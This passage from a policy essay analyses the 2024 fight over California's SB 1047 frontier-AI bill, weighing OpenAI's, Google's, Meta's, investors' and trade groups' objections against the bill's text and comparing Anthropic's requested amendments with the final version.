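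Kwon's objection was also unusually hard for Wiener to meet, because California cannot order a federal agency to enforce a California law. The state could have accepted compliance with a comparable federal standard in place of its own, or written the law to expire once Congress passed one, but OpenAI asked for neither. A year later, OpenAI (2025) did ask Newsom to bring state rules into line with national standards, so the company was capable of proposing this kind of compromise.

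### Two former employees answer

William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo had resigned from OpenAI because they no longer trusted it to develop AI safely. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), sent to Newsom and the leaders of both houses on August 22, they wrote that they were "disappointed but not surprised" by the company's opposition and that its complaints did not seem to be in good faith.

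Their most useful point was that Congress can preempt, or override, a state law whenever it chooses, so passing SB 1047 would not have stopped anyone from writing the national rules that OpenAI preferred. California could have acted in August 2024 and let federal law replace its rules later. Kwon did not answer this point in his letter. His best answer would be that state laws can be politically hard to displace, especially if members of Congress think the federal replacement is weaker.

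Saunders and Kokotajlo also argued that the federal measures OpenAI had named did not protect whistleblowers or stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. On the predicted exodus, they recalled that OpenAI had threatened to leave the European Union over its AI Act but had stayed. They contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had listed its concerns, asked for changes and then concluded that the amended bill was probably beneficial.

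The two men were not neutral, since they had left in protest and OpenAI had required departing staff to promise not to criticise it or risk losing shares worth millions of dollars. They also claimed that OpenAI knew the federal measures were no substitute for the bill, but gave no evidence of what its executives believed. Their letter shows that OpenAI's case was weak, but not that it was dishonest.

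At least one of Kokotajlo's claims for the bill was doubtful as well. In The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, he said the bill would have prevented a 2022 incident or led an employee to report it promptly. Microsoft had given a few thousand users in India an early OpenAI model, GPT-4, without the approval that OpenAI's procedures required. But no model known in 2024 had reached the bill's compute threshold, so the bill's testing rules would not have applied to GPT-4. Its whistleblower clause would have protected a report only if the release broke the law or posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

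OpenAI had answered some of Kokotajlo's criticisms earlier in August. One spokesperson told The Markup that OpenAI's policy protected employees' right to raise issues, including with state agencies, and another said that the company had dropped the non-disparagement terms. Neither spokesperson explained why employees should rely on a policy that OpenAI could change, when SB 1047 would have put that protection into law.

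### What became of the federal measures

Kwon wrote that members of Congress had proposed bills "to regulate frontier AI models", and gave three examples. None would have regulated frontier models the way SB 1047 would have. By his description, the Future of AI Innovation Act would have given congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, a new federal body for testing models. The CREATE AI Act would have widened researchers' access to computing and data, and the third bill was about AI education.

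President Biden's executive order of October 2023 went further by requiring developers of very large models to report their training runs and safety test results to the federal government. It used the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 1047, but it did not require developers to publish a safety plan or hold back a dangerous model. Even if every measure Kwon named had survived and passed, developers would have had far fewer duties than under the California bill.

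| Measure in OpenAI's letter | Main effect on developers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | Report large training runs and test results | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | No binding safety duties | Congress did not pass it |
| CREATE AI Act | No binding safety duties | Congress did not pass it |
| US AI Safety Institute | Voluntary testing | The Trump administration renamed and redirected it |

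The CHRO Association, a group for human resources executives, described the order's revocation as part of a wider effort to speed up AI development and avoid burdensome security rules. The AI Safety Institute continued as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously to give CAISI a basis in law, roughly as the Future of AI Innovation Act would have done two years earlier. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the committee also voted 29 to 0 to do the same for the National AI Research Resource, the project behind the CREATE AI Act.

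CAISI was also short of money. Congress had given it up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. The new bill would authorise $20 million a year, which its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called insufficient. He proposed $100 million and then withdrew the amendment. According to the Brennan Center, the administration also cut a third of the staff and forced out nearly all the senior career officials at CISA, the federal agency that protects critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. By 2026, federal expertise was therefore a weaker argument against a state law than when Kwon made it.

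But the federal government still pursued testing. In May 2026 it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June, Trump ordered national security agencies to build a classified system for measuring models' hacking abilities. Participating developers may have to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they first release it to selected partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). California could not have built a classified testing system, which supports Kwon's view that federal agencies can do things a state can't.

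The system is voluntary, though, and much of it is secret. The White House finished its testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports on models. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House about such reports in a letter. SB 1047 would have required developers to publish their safety plans and audit reports, with redactions.

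In mid-September 2026 Congress still had no agreed plan for frontier AI. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson said of the companies that "they can self-regulate", and that Trump called the latest warnings about AI a "hoax". Several members had introduced bills that would place real duties on developers. One from Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would make large developers publish safety frameworks that address catastrophic risk, and would block state laws on AI development for three years. Another House bill proposed audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The duties in these bills are much the same as those OpenAI had opposed in California two years earlier.

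### What OpenAI could have known

Judging the letter by all of this would be unfair, because Kwon wrote it in August 2024, eleven weeks before a presidential election that either candidate could have won. He could not have known that Trump would revoke the order, that CISA would lose a third of its staff, or that officials would restrict what the renamed institute published.

He had plenty of warning that the federal route was uncertain. A new president can revoke a predecessor's executive order, and in July the Republican Party had promised in its platform to repeal this one. Wiener cited that promise as a reason to pass SB 1047, according to The Markup, and told start-up founders that he had no confidence in federal action. Wiener wrote in his letter to Lofgren that, apart from the TikTok law, Congress had not passed major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks to share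 data".

Anthropic also worried that Congress would not act within "the necessary window of time", a remark that Saunders and Kokotajlo quoted. Its doubts are harder to dismiss than those of a politician defending his own bill, because Anthropic competes with OpenAI and would have faced the same duties under SB 1047.

OpenAI could reasonably have been more hopeful about Congress than Anthropic was. It could also have believed that Congress should set up a competent testing institute first and impose duties on developers later. But Kwon did not propose any such duties or say when they might come. Nor did he say what should protect the public if Congress did nothing, which by then was the most likely outcome for at least the next year or two.

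### How the letter does on the five questions

Kwon objected specifically to enforcement by the state, but the only remedy he offered was to leave regulation to the federal government. He was also vague about what OpenAI would support instead, since a "clear federal framework" could mean anything from the licences Altman proposed to a list of voluntary standards.

The August amendments are a poor test of OpenAI's sincerity because Kwon did not base his objections on the clauses that Wiener had removed. His objections would have applied to almost any California law on frontier models, even a mild one. OpenAI therefore did not invent new complaints after legislators had met its old ones, but no change to the developer's duties would have satisfied it.

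OpenAI's preference for federal rules was consistent with Altman's earlier request to Congress for a national or global agency. But Altman had also asked for licences, tests and audits, and Kwon asked for none of them. This difference is the most damaging to OpenAI's case, because a company that tells a state legislator to leave regulation to Congress should ask Congress for similar rules. The position required little of OpenAI and spared it legal duties for as long as Congress failed to act.

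Kwon's objection in the letter was about which government should act, so a federal law with comparable duties would remove it. He did not argue that scientists could not test models or that developers did not know how to write a safety plan.

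## Why did Google, Meta, Microsoft and venture investors oppose it?

Google, Meta and the venture investors objected to what SB 1047 would do, whereas OpenAI had mainly argued about which government should regulate frontier models. They predicted that the bill would punish developers for other people's misuse, discourage the release of open-weight models, force developers to build a "kill switch" and burden start-ups. Readers can check these claims against the version of the bill that was current when each critic wrote.

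### What the three companies wrote

Before its hearing on June 18, 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) listed the organisations that had registered a position on the bill. The opponents were trade associations, and no large AI developer appeared on either side.

Meta wrote to Wiener in its own name that month, in a five-page letter from Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer for policy. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* described the letter as the company's first public attack on state AI regulation. Sherman said Meta shared Wiener's aim of developing the most capable models safely, but he accused legislators of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and of placing "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". He also argued that the bill would discourage releases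 of open-weight models like Meta's Llama, which users had downloaded more than 300 million times, according to The Markup.

Sherman's point about missing standards was weaker because the June text required each developer, rather than California, to choose tests and results that would give "reasonable assurance" of safety. At the Seoul summit in May, Meta had promised to define its own thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how it would stay below them. It had therefore volunteered to do much of the work that Sherman called unrealistic, but it had not agreed to face lawsuits over how well it did that work.

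Google warned that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", The Markup reported. That claim is hard to reconcile with the European Union's AI Act, which set its comparable threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. A model too small for SB 1047 could already have faced extra duties in Europe.

Microsoft also sent legislators a long letter, but one of its lobbyists told the journalist Garrison Lovely that the company was officially neutral and would prefer a national law. Lovely (2024), in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, contrasted this with the "unusually strong positions" that Google and Meta had taken against the bill.

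None of these three news accounts mentions an amendment that Google, Meta or Microsoft asked for. There may have been some, since reporters often leave out drafting suggestions. But Lovely described Anthropic's requested changes in detail, and reported only that Google and Meta opposed the bill.

The Markup noted that the three companies also wrote little about the bill's whistleblower protections. Google declined to comment on them, and Meta declined to make its California policy lead available. Opponents have no duty to praise the parts of a bill they like, and some of the letters may have been written before legislators strengthened the protections after the June hearing. Still, the protections didn't depend on safety benchmarks and would have put little burden on developers. A company that shared the bill's goals could easily have endorsed them by August, when reporters asked.

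### Responsibility for what other people do

The critics' best argument was about responsibility for models that other people had modified. Under the June text, a developer could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a "derivative" of it, could cause or enable a critical harm. Derivatives included copies that other people had fine-tuned using up to 3 × 10^25 operations, which is 30 percent of the computing power that made a model "covered".

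The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, who otherwise defended the bill, doubted that a developer could guarantee safety across such a wide range of modifications. They cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. OpenAI told customers that fine-tuning began to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. On those figures, someone could noticeably alter a model with about one 65-millionth as much data as its original training used. A noticeable change is far from a dangerous one, but the bill would have kept the original developer responsible for much heavier modifications.

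The committee responded by letting a state agency adjust the limit from 2027, which did not help developers deciding whether to release a model before then. The August amendments added a $10 million cost test for fine-tuning and changed the standard to reasonable care. However, developers still had to consider what others might do with their models, so this objection remained after every round of amendments.

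The California Chamber of Commerce, the business lobby that led the main opposing coalition, turned this reasonable worry into a false claim. Its *Floor Alert*, sent to Assembly members in late August, compared developers to engine makers who must guarantee that nobody will ever build a dangerous car around their engine, and who are "automatically liable" if somebody does. The bill required no such guarantee and imposed no automatic liability. Even the stricter June text defined "reasonable assurance" as less than "full certainty or practical certainty", and the attorney general would have had to show that the developer had broken one of its own duties. By the time the alert went out, the bill's standard had changed to reasonable care.

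In the same document, CalChamber asked the better question of whether it could ever be reasonable to release a model if its developer can't rule out a catastrophe caused by a third party. Ordinary negligence law suggests it could, because courts weigh the likelihood and severity of foreseeable harm. But no court had applied that reasoning to a case involving an AI model and a biological weapon, so a cautious lawyer could not have promised a developer a particular outcome.

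### The case for open-weight models

The problem is worst for developers who let anyone download their models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, improve its safeguards and cut off a dangerous customer. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can do none of these things for the copies other people run. SB 1047 applied the same test to both kinds of release, but developers of open-weight models would have found it much harder to pass. If users can cheaply strip out a model's safeguards, the developer has to judge the model as if it had none.

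Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) made this case in a letter to Wiener on August 8. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, EleutherAI is a nonprofit research group that publishes open models, and Hugging Face runs a popular site for sharing them. They argued that the law should assign responsibility according to who can cause or prevent a harm. They wrote that a company that makes a word processor can't give an assurance that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They also said that open models let outside researchers and regulators test for risks, and give universities and small businesses cheaper access to AI.

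The ransom note is a weak comparison, because the bill concerned mass casualties and losses of at least $500 million, and it excluded harm from information that was already publicly accessible. The three organisations had a stronger argument against the duty to name tests that would give reasonable assurance about derivative models. A developer can test its own model and some modified versions, but not every version that others might build later.

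Supporters of the bill could reply that nobody should publish a model if doing so creates an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. The disagreement is about how often publishing a model would create such a risk. The committee's staff thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm, and SB 1047 applied only to models trained with about ten times as much computing power as the most advanced ones of the time. On that view, the bill did not threaten any existing open-weight model. Developers would have faced the difficult decisions with later models, and a company's lawyers might well have advised against a release that a court would eventually have allowed. The public would then have lost the benefits of an open model that was safe enough to publish.

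Unlike Google or Meta, the three organisations had no frontier model business to protect. Hugging Face still had some interest in the outcome, because it depends on a steady supply of open models. It was also a founding member of the AI Alliance, a group launched by IBM and Meta that later supported a veto.

Their letter was also more useful to legislators than the reported parts of Meta's. They praised CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster, and asked for specific changes. They wanted "reasonable assurance" defined more clearly, and a week later Wiener replaced it with "reasonable care". They objected to giving the Frontier Model Division so much discretion over which models the bill covered. Wiener removed the division from the bill, although another agency would still have reset the compute threshold, and the bill itself still set the $100 million floor. They also wanted the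 definition of open-source AI broadened to include models released with legal or technical restrictions. That would have made little practical difference, because in the June text the definition mattered mainly to an advisory committee.

The amendments did not remove the original developer's responsibility for derivatives, and the organisations had said that the bill needed changes to its "fundamental structure". Mozilla thanked Wiener for his collaboration in its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), published later that month, but still opposed the bill. It feared that AI would become more closed and concentrated in a few large companies, and therefore less safe. Mozilla's continued opposition is not a sign of bad faith, because the amendments had not resolved its main objection.

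Meta had the same unanswered objection, and it had more to lose than Mozilla because it released the most prominent American open-weight models. Meta therefore had a commercial reason to make the argument, but it was also more credible than most companies in describing an effect on its own plans.

### The kill switch and the thresholds

The complaint about shutdowns was much weaker by the summer. CalChamber had warned in March that requiring developers to build shutdown capabilities into models would make it harder to release them openly. In June it complained that a new exception for open models was too hard to interpret. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection simplified the clause so that a developer could meet it by being able to turn off the hardware running its own copies, and the staff wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy".

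Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, still objected to the shutdown requirement in an August 2 letter to Wiener (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). It pointed out that the words "controlled by a developer" applied only to derivatives, and argued that, read literally, the bill required developers to shut down even covered models they did not control. But the bill defined derivatives to include any "unmodified copy" of a covered model, which undermines this reading. A copy of Llama on a stranger's computer would therefore have been a derivative, and Meta would not have had to shut it down.

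The firm also argued that every developer would need a kill switch, since nobody could know before training whether the bill would cover a model. But the bill's two tests were the amount and cost of the computing power used in training, which developers budget for in advance, so only those close to the thresholds would have been in much doubt.

Complaints that the bill was vague had more substance, especially early on. The March text relied on a model's expected performance and on an undefined "reasonable margin for safety", and Wiener had dropped both by late June. The term "reasonable assurance" stayed in the bill until August, defined only by what it did not mean.

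CalChamber still called the bill vague after these changes. It told Assembly members that "critical harms" included automated phishing campaigns, in which software sends fraudulent messages to steal passwords. But a phishing campaign could count only if it caused mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage, or something comparably grave. CalChamber also objected that computing power is a poor measure of danger, because a small model might be dangerous and a large one harmless. This criticism is reasonable, but the natural fix would be to cover some smaller models too, which CalChamber was not asking for.

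### Start-ups and the threat of jail

Y Combinator, a San Francisco company that funds and trains start-ups, circulated a letter against the bill that more than 130 founders signed. According to The Markup, the letter claimed that vague language could "kill California tech" and that developers might be jailed merely for failing to foresee how others would misuse their software.

The second claim was false. The bill required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, but perjury requires a knowing lie, not just a failure to foresee something. Wiener made this point in a July 1 letter to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, and added that the bill did not cover start-ups. He asked both firms for detailed proposals, which he said he had been requesting for months from Y Combinator, one of the first organisations he consulted in 2023.

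Wiener's letter was not fully accurate either. He told the firms that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe followed a developer's failure to take precautions, but the bill's June text also allowed a lawsuit over an imminent threat to public safety.

Andreessen Horowitz conceded in its August 2 reply that Wiener was "generally correct" about perjury, but it made a better argument than Y Combinator had. A senior officer would have to swear to judgements about how much harm a model might cause and how likely the company's safety plan was to fail. The firm expected lawyers to protect their clients by listing every imaginable danger, which would make the certificates less informative. It cited research on financial disclosure showing that analysts made worse decisions when companies disclosed too much. Wiener removed the perjury clause two weeks later.

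The firm's claim that the bill would cover start-ups was weaker. It said early-stage companies "routinely" passed the $100 million threshold because many had raised more than that from investors. But the threshold applied to spending on computing power to train one model, and a company that has raised $100 million also has to pay its staff, run its products and train other models.

The firm also misread the rule on fine-tuning. It wrote that at least three existing models exceeded the limit of 3 × 10^25 operations: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and probably GPT-4. But it was counting the operations used in the models' original training, and the limit applied to people who fine-tuned a model that was already covered. No model was yet covered, so nobody could have crossed the limit. The firm then predicted that the number of covered models, which was still zero, would at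 least triple within a year.

The June text defined a developer as someone who had trained a covered model or fine-tuned one beyond the limit. A start-up that adapted a downloaded model for its customers without exceeding that limit was not a developer, so the claim that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" was also false.

The firm did find a gap in the bill. The fine-tuning threshold had no minimum cost, so smaller companies would have reached it as computing power became cheaper. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, 3 × 10^25 would cost $30 million, and that price was likely to fall. The August amendments closed this gap by adding a $10 million minimum for spending on fine-tuning, so falling prices would not have brought ordinary companies under SB 1047. The firm's comparison with the export controls of the 1990s, whose definition of a supercomputer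 would now include an iPhone, therefore no longer applied.

Start-ups could still have suffered indirectly. Many build products on open-weight models because these are cheap to use and easy to adapt. If Meta had stopped publishing its best models, those companies would have had to pay a rival for access or use something worse. This is the strongest version of the start-up argument, and it depends on the open-weight argument. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, raised a different concern. It told the committee in June that the bill would entrench the largest developers because it treated derivatives of existing models more leniently than newly trained ones.

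Andreessen Horowitz made another argument that OpenAI had not. The bill did not say that a developer had to do business in California to be covered. The firm inferred that a court would apply the law only inside the state, so developers could avoid it by moving. It also argued that the bill would burden trade between states so heavily that it would be unconstitutional. Lawyers often argue in the alternative, but these two points conflict, since a law that developers could easily escape would burden them less. Wiener could have answered the first point by adding one sentence to the bill, while the second would threaten almost any state law that imposed serious duties on AI developers.

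The firm offered no replacement wording in its 14 pages, but it asked Wiener to reconsider the perjury clause and said it was willing to talk. It named particular clauses, which OpenAI did not do three weeks later, and the August amendments met several of its objections. But it argued more broadly that governments should regulate harmful results, not model development, and no amendment to SB 1047 could have met that objection.

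The firm presented itself as a defender of small companies. Lovely pointed out that it had also invested in OpenAI and that its cofounder Marc Andreessen sat on Meta's board. The firm had recently backed a start-up founded by Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist whose article against the bill in *Fortune* repeated the warning about a kill switch. Lovely, who plainly favoured the bill, accused the firm's partners of lying. The errors in the August letter are serious for a document signed by a chief legal officer, but lawyers reading the bill as unfavourably as possible could also have made them.

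### How the trade associations worked

CalChamber's coalition began its campaign well before any of the companies wrote publicly. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) published the coalition's first letter, which is dated March 26. Eight associations signed it, including TechNet, a lobbying group for technology companies.

The letter was detailed and partly right. For example, the coalition complained that the exemption made developers judge a model before they could test it, and in June the committee quoted this complaint and abolished the exemption. The coalition went too far in concluding that this problem would stop developers from training frontier models at all, since the exemption was optional. The coalition had also said that developers of open-weight models could not monitor every use of their models to report safety incidents. The June text limited those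 reports to the covered model and any derivatives the developer controlled.

The coalition also wanted the US AI Safety Institute to finish its work first, "after which" legislators could consider safety plans tied to the institute's standards. That looks like a sincere appeal to research, since the coalition identified the missing work and what might change its mind.

The coalition's position hardly changed as the bill was amended. In a letter dated May 8, the Software and Information Industry Association opposed the April 30 version (SIIA, 2024). In June, CalChamber acknowledged that recent amendments took "important steps" for the open-source community, but remained opposed. On August 9, it publicised criticism from university researchers and Representative Lofgren alongside its own (CalChamber, 2024). A week later, the Assembly Appropriations Committee adopted amendments that the Los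 Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) said were meant to make the bill "more palatable to Silicon Valley".

The coalition's position became unconditional in the late-August alert. CalChamber told Assembly members that the bill was "fundamentally flawed" and that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair it. It acknowledged the changes to the perjury clause and to the timing of the duties, but said they left most of its concerns unaddressed. It also noted that the Safety Institute had published draft guidance in July. The coalition had used the institute's unfinished work in March as a reason to wait, but now used its progress as evidence that the federal government was acting and California should do nothing.

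CalChamber softened this position a little after the bill passed. In a September 6 letter asking Newsom to veto it, CalChamber (2024) and 13 other organisations wrote that there was "no fixing this bill", but that they would support "something similar" the next year, perhaps based on the institute's new standards. The final version of SB 1047 already required developers to consider guidance from the institute's parent agency. The signatories did not explain why they could accept a similar bill in 2025 if this one could not be fixed.

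Other associations were more open to compromise. BSA | The Software Alliance, which represents business software companies, wrote to the committee chair on June 11 and registered as "oppose unless amended" (BSA, 2024). A trade association could therefore make its opposition conditional if its members wanted that.

A second coalition, organised by free-market and technology groups, was more open about its reasons. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), its members accepted that Wiener's side had made amendments "in good faith", but said these could not fix the bill's fundamental problem, that it regulated the development of models. There is a respectable argument for this view, because the same model can write a school timetable or help a criminal, depending on the user. But punishing someone who has used a biological weapon comes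 too late for the victims, while the developer can test the model before anyone has it. People can reasonably disagree about whether to regulate development, and better safety tests would not settle the question.

The associations sometimes repeated old arguments without checking them against the current bill. In an August 6 letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, the National Venture Capital Association complained that developers would have to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability, words that Wiener had removed about two months earlier (NVCA, 2024). Part of the letter closely followed the coalition's March text, including a clause about certifying a model as safe "even if someone removes all the protections". CalChamber made a similar mistake in its August alert and again in September, when it quoted a rule about customers who meant to "deploy"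 a covered model, although legislators had changed the word to "train" in June.

The details of the bill do not seem to have mattered much to some opponents. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) had told the Appropriations Committee that it was ready to work on "a path forward". The mid-August amendments removed the threat of imprisonment and the Frontier Model Division, both of which the association had complained about. NVCA (2024) still asked Newsom for a veto on September 12.

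Large AI developers belonged to these groups. Lovely reported that TechNet's members included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple, all of which had signed the White House commitments. CalChamber's August alert cited those commitments as evidence that a national approach was working, although they were a stopgap meant to lead to the kind of law CalChamber was opposing.

The associations also made objections that some of their members did not. In March, TechNet and its partners called the bill's requirements "vague and impractical, if not technically infeasible". Anthropic, a TechNet member, told the legislature in July that the required safety plans resembled its own policy and that the burden of such a policy was reasonable. OpenAI's letter in August did not call any of the bill's duties for developers unworkable. Google's and Meta's complaints were much closer to the coalition's.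 After the bill passed, SIIA and the Consumer Technology Association (2024) added that the metrics for AI safety "remain in their infancy".

A company is not responsible for everything its association writes. TechNet has many members that do not train AI models, and the wider opposition in June included land title insurers, fuel retailers and road barricade suppliers. Anthropic showed its disagreement by publishing its own position. OpenAI took no public position until August, so for almost five months the clearest public statement from any group it belonged to was that SB 1047 should not pass.

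## What did Anthropic ask for, and did it keep its word?

Anthropic put its terms in writing before legislators made their largest amendments to SB 1047, so it is easier to check whether it kept its word than whether its rivals did. On July 23, 2024, it told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee which parts of the bill it would keep, which it would cut, and under what conditions it would support the result. Four weeks later, after legislators had made many of the changes it requested, it gave Newsom its opinion of the amended bill.

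### What Anthropic wanted to keep and to cut

Anthropic's July position was "support if amended", so it did not support the bill as it stood. But it thought the bill had a "safety core" worth keeping: frontier developers should have a safety plan, be honest with the public about how it works, and have an incentive to make it effective. Anthropic wanted this in law because it didn't believe companies had adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks on their own.

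Anthropic objected mainly to what it called "broad pre-harm enforcement". The July 3 print of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have let the state fine a developer whose safety and security protocol (SSP) did not give "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe, even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic also wanted to abolish the Frontier Model Division, because officials who had not built a frontier model themselves would be defining standards in a field that had no settled ones. It also wanted to remove clauses that it thought did little to prevent catastrophes, such as price schedules, checks on cloud customers and some of the employment rules.

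Anthropic called the July bill "prescriptive", which was only partly fair. Developers would have chosen their own tests and only had to "consider" the division's guidance. But the division would also have drafted model jury instructions that took account of its regulations. If the courts had adopted those instructions, a developer that ignored the division might have fared worse at trial.

### The deterrence model

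Anthropic proposed what it called a deterrence model. Any company that spent more than $100 million training a model would have to write and publish an SSP, but the state would not decide what went into it. If a catastrophe followed, a court would examine the plan. The developer would share liability if its plan fell short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to the catastrophe, even if somebody else carried out the attack.

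Anthropic wrote that best practices in AI safety were still "the subject of original scientific research", and its own policy, the first in the industry, was less than a year old. A state agency might therefore require measures that didn't work, or lock companies into early methods after better ones had appeared. Anthropic argued that because developers knew their models best, the law should make them pay for bad results and let them work out how to avoid them. A court judging a disaster afterwards also has an easier task than a regulator trying to prevent one, because it knows what went wrong and can compare the developer's plan with what others were doing at the time.

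Anthropic accepted more responsibility for other people's misuse than most of the industry. It agreed that a court should not blame a laptop manufacturer for a terrorist attack planned on one of its laptops, because the manufacturer can't realistically prevent it. But developers can train a model to refuse, so in Anthropic's view they have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. The California Chamber of Commerce and Mozilla later compared AI developers to makers of engines and word processors, a kind of comparison Anthropic had already rejected for its own products.

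Anthropic's summary of its proposal gave the state less power than its detailed list of amendments did. In the summary, the state could act before a catastrophe only to make companies publish their plans and tell the truth about following them. Under the detailed list, the state could also sue a company that failed to implement its plan, or step in when there was an imminent, catastrophic risk to the public. The state could therefore have sued a company for ignoring its plan before anything went wrong, but not for having a weak one.

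### What legislators accepted

The letter contained six major requests and nine minor ones. Anthropic said it was "committed to supporting the bill if all of our proposed amendments are made", but that it "may or may not support the bill" if the committee agreed to only some of them. The table compares the main requests with the text the California Legislature passed.

| Anthropic's request | Final bill | Result |
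|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Division abolished, some powers moved to the Government Operations Agency | Mostly met |
| Before harm, enforce only against missing, ignored or misrepresented plans and imminent catastrophic risks | Fines only after harm or an imminent threat, but injunctions for any breach | Partly met |
| Make the quality of the SSP a factor in judging reasonable care | One of four factors | Met |
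| Drop uniform pricing | Dropped | Met |
| Drop checks on customers of large computing clusters | Kept | Refused |
| Protect whistleblowers only over false statements and breaches of the SSP | Protection still covers unreasonable risks from any AI model | Refused |
| Allow 15 days to report safety incidents | 72 hours | Refused |
| Remove references to perjury | Removed | Met |
| Set the fine-tuning threshold at $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | $10 million, plus the existing compute threshold | Partly met |

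False statements to the authorities could now bring only civil penalties, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024).

The bill also changed in Anthropic's favor on several smaller points. The July version required developers to describe their tests before training began, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Anthropic considered this impractical because training can take months. Under the final bill, developers had to record that detail only before they used or released the model, "as and when reasonably possible". Legislators also reworded a clause that might have stopped outsiders from testing a model until the developer had tested it.

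Other minor requests had mixed results. Contractors no longer had to run their own reporting channels for whistleblowers, but the bill still barred them from silencing or punishing employees who went to the authorities. Anthropic had asked for an exclusion for authorised military and intelligence operations, but legislators instead exempted products where the bill's requirements strictly conflicted with a federal contract. They kept the catch-all category of "other grave harms", which Anthropic had called vague. They also removed deletion of a model from the list of orders a court could make, but did not add Anthropic's suggested alternative of locking away a few secure copies.

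Shortly after the August amendments, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *AI #78* that Anthropic had got all or most of what it wanted on five of its six major requests, and at least part of what it wanted on eight of its nine minor ones. His count is slightly generous because it includes the narrower whistleblower protections as a success. He said the 72-hour deadline survived because it matched an existing requirement for reporting cybersecurity incidents, and Anthropic's argument didn't fully justify treating AI incidents differently.

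Wiener told TechCrunch he believed he had "addressed the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry" (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). In its letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) said the amended bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Wiener's description is fair for the Frontier Model Division and the fines, but Anthropic's is fairer for enforcement as a whole, because the attorney general could still go to court before any harm had occurred. Lovely reported just before the amendments that Wiener was reluctant to give up this power.

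### One attack under three versions of the bill

To see the differences, suppose a company spends $150 million on computing power to train a covered model and releases it in 2026. Its safety and security protocol hardly mentions cyberattacks, although rival developers test for them thoroughly. The company publishes this weak protocol and follows it exactly. In 2027 an attacker uses precise instructions from the model to shut down a regional power grid, causing $600 million of damage, which is above the bill's $500 million threshold for a critical harm.

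Under the July bill, the attorney general could have sued before the attack, arguing that the plan did not give reasonable assurance. The fine could have reached $15 million, a tenth of the computing cost. But a court could have ordered the company to modify or shut down the model only if the model had already caused harm or posed an imminent threat. After the attack, the state could have sought the fine, damages, punitive damages and an order to shut down or delete the model.

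Under Anthropic's proposal, the state could have acted on this plan before the attack only if it knew a catastrophe was imminent. After the attack, the company would probably have shared liability with the attacker, because its plan fell short of what its rivals were doing and the missing tests contributed to the damage. If the company had written a good plan and ignored it, the state could have sued before any attack.

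Under the final bill, the attorney general could have asked a court to make the company improve its testing, or perhaps withdraw the model, without showing that anyone had been harmed. The state could not have fined the company at that stage unless the threat was imminent. An outside auditor would have reviewed the company's compliance, and the company would have had to publish a redacted report. After the attack, the company could have faced a fine of up to $15 million and much larger damages if the state proved it had not taken reasonable care. The court would have weighed the quality of the company's plan and compared it with similar developers' plans.

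The attacker would have been liable in all three cases, and so would a developer that was negligent under ordinary law. Both versions of the bill left that law in place, and Anthropic wanted to clarify it.

Between July and August, legislators removed nearly all the fines that the bill allowed before harm occurred and instead let courts issue orders at that stage, which the July version had hardly allowed. This did not clearly weaken the bill's safety protections. A company that can spend $150 million on one training run might just pay a $15 million fine, whereas a court order could make it change its tests.

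### The letter to Newsom

In the second letter, dated August 21, Amodei wrote that the bill was now "substantially improved, to the point where we believe its benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this". He expected compliance to be feasible for companies like his, and said that Anthropic's worries about innovation had greatly diminished.

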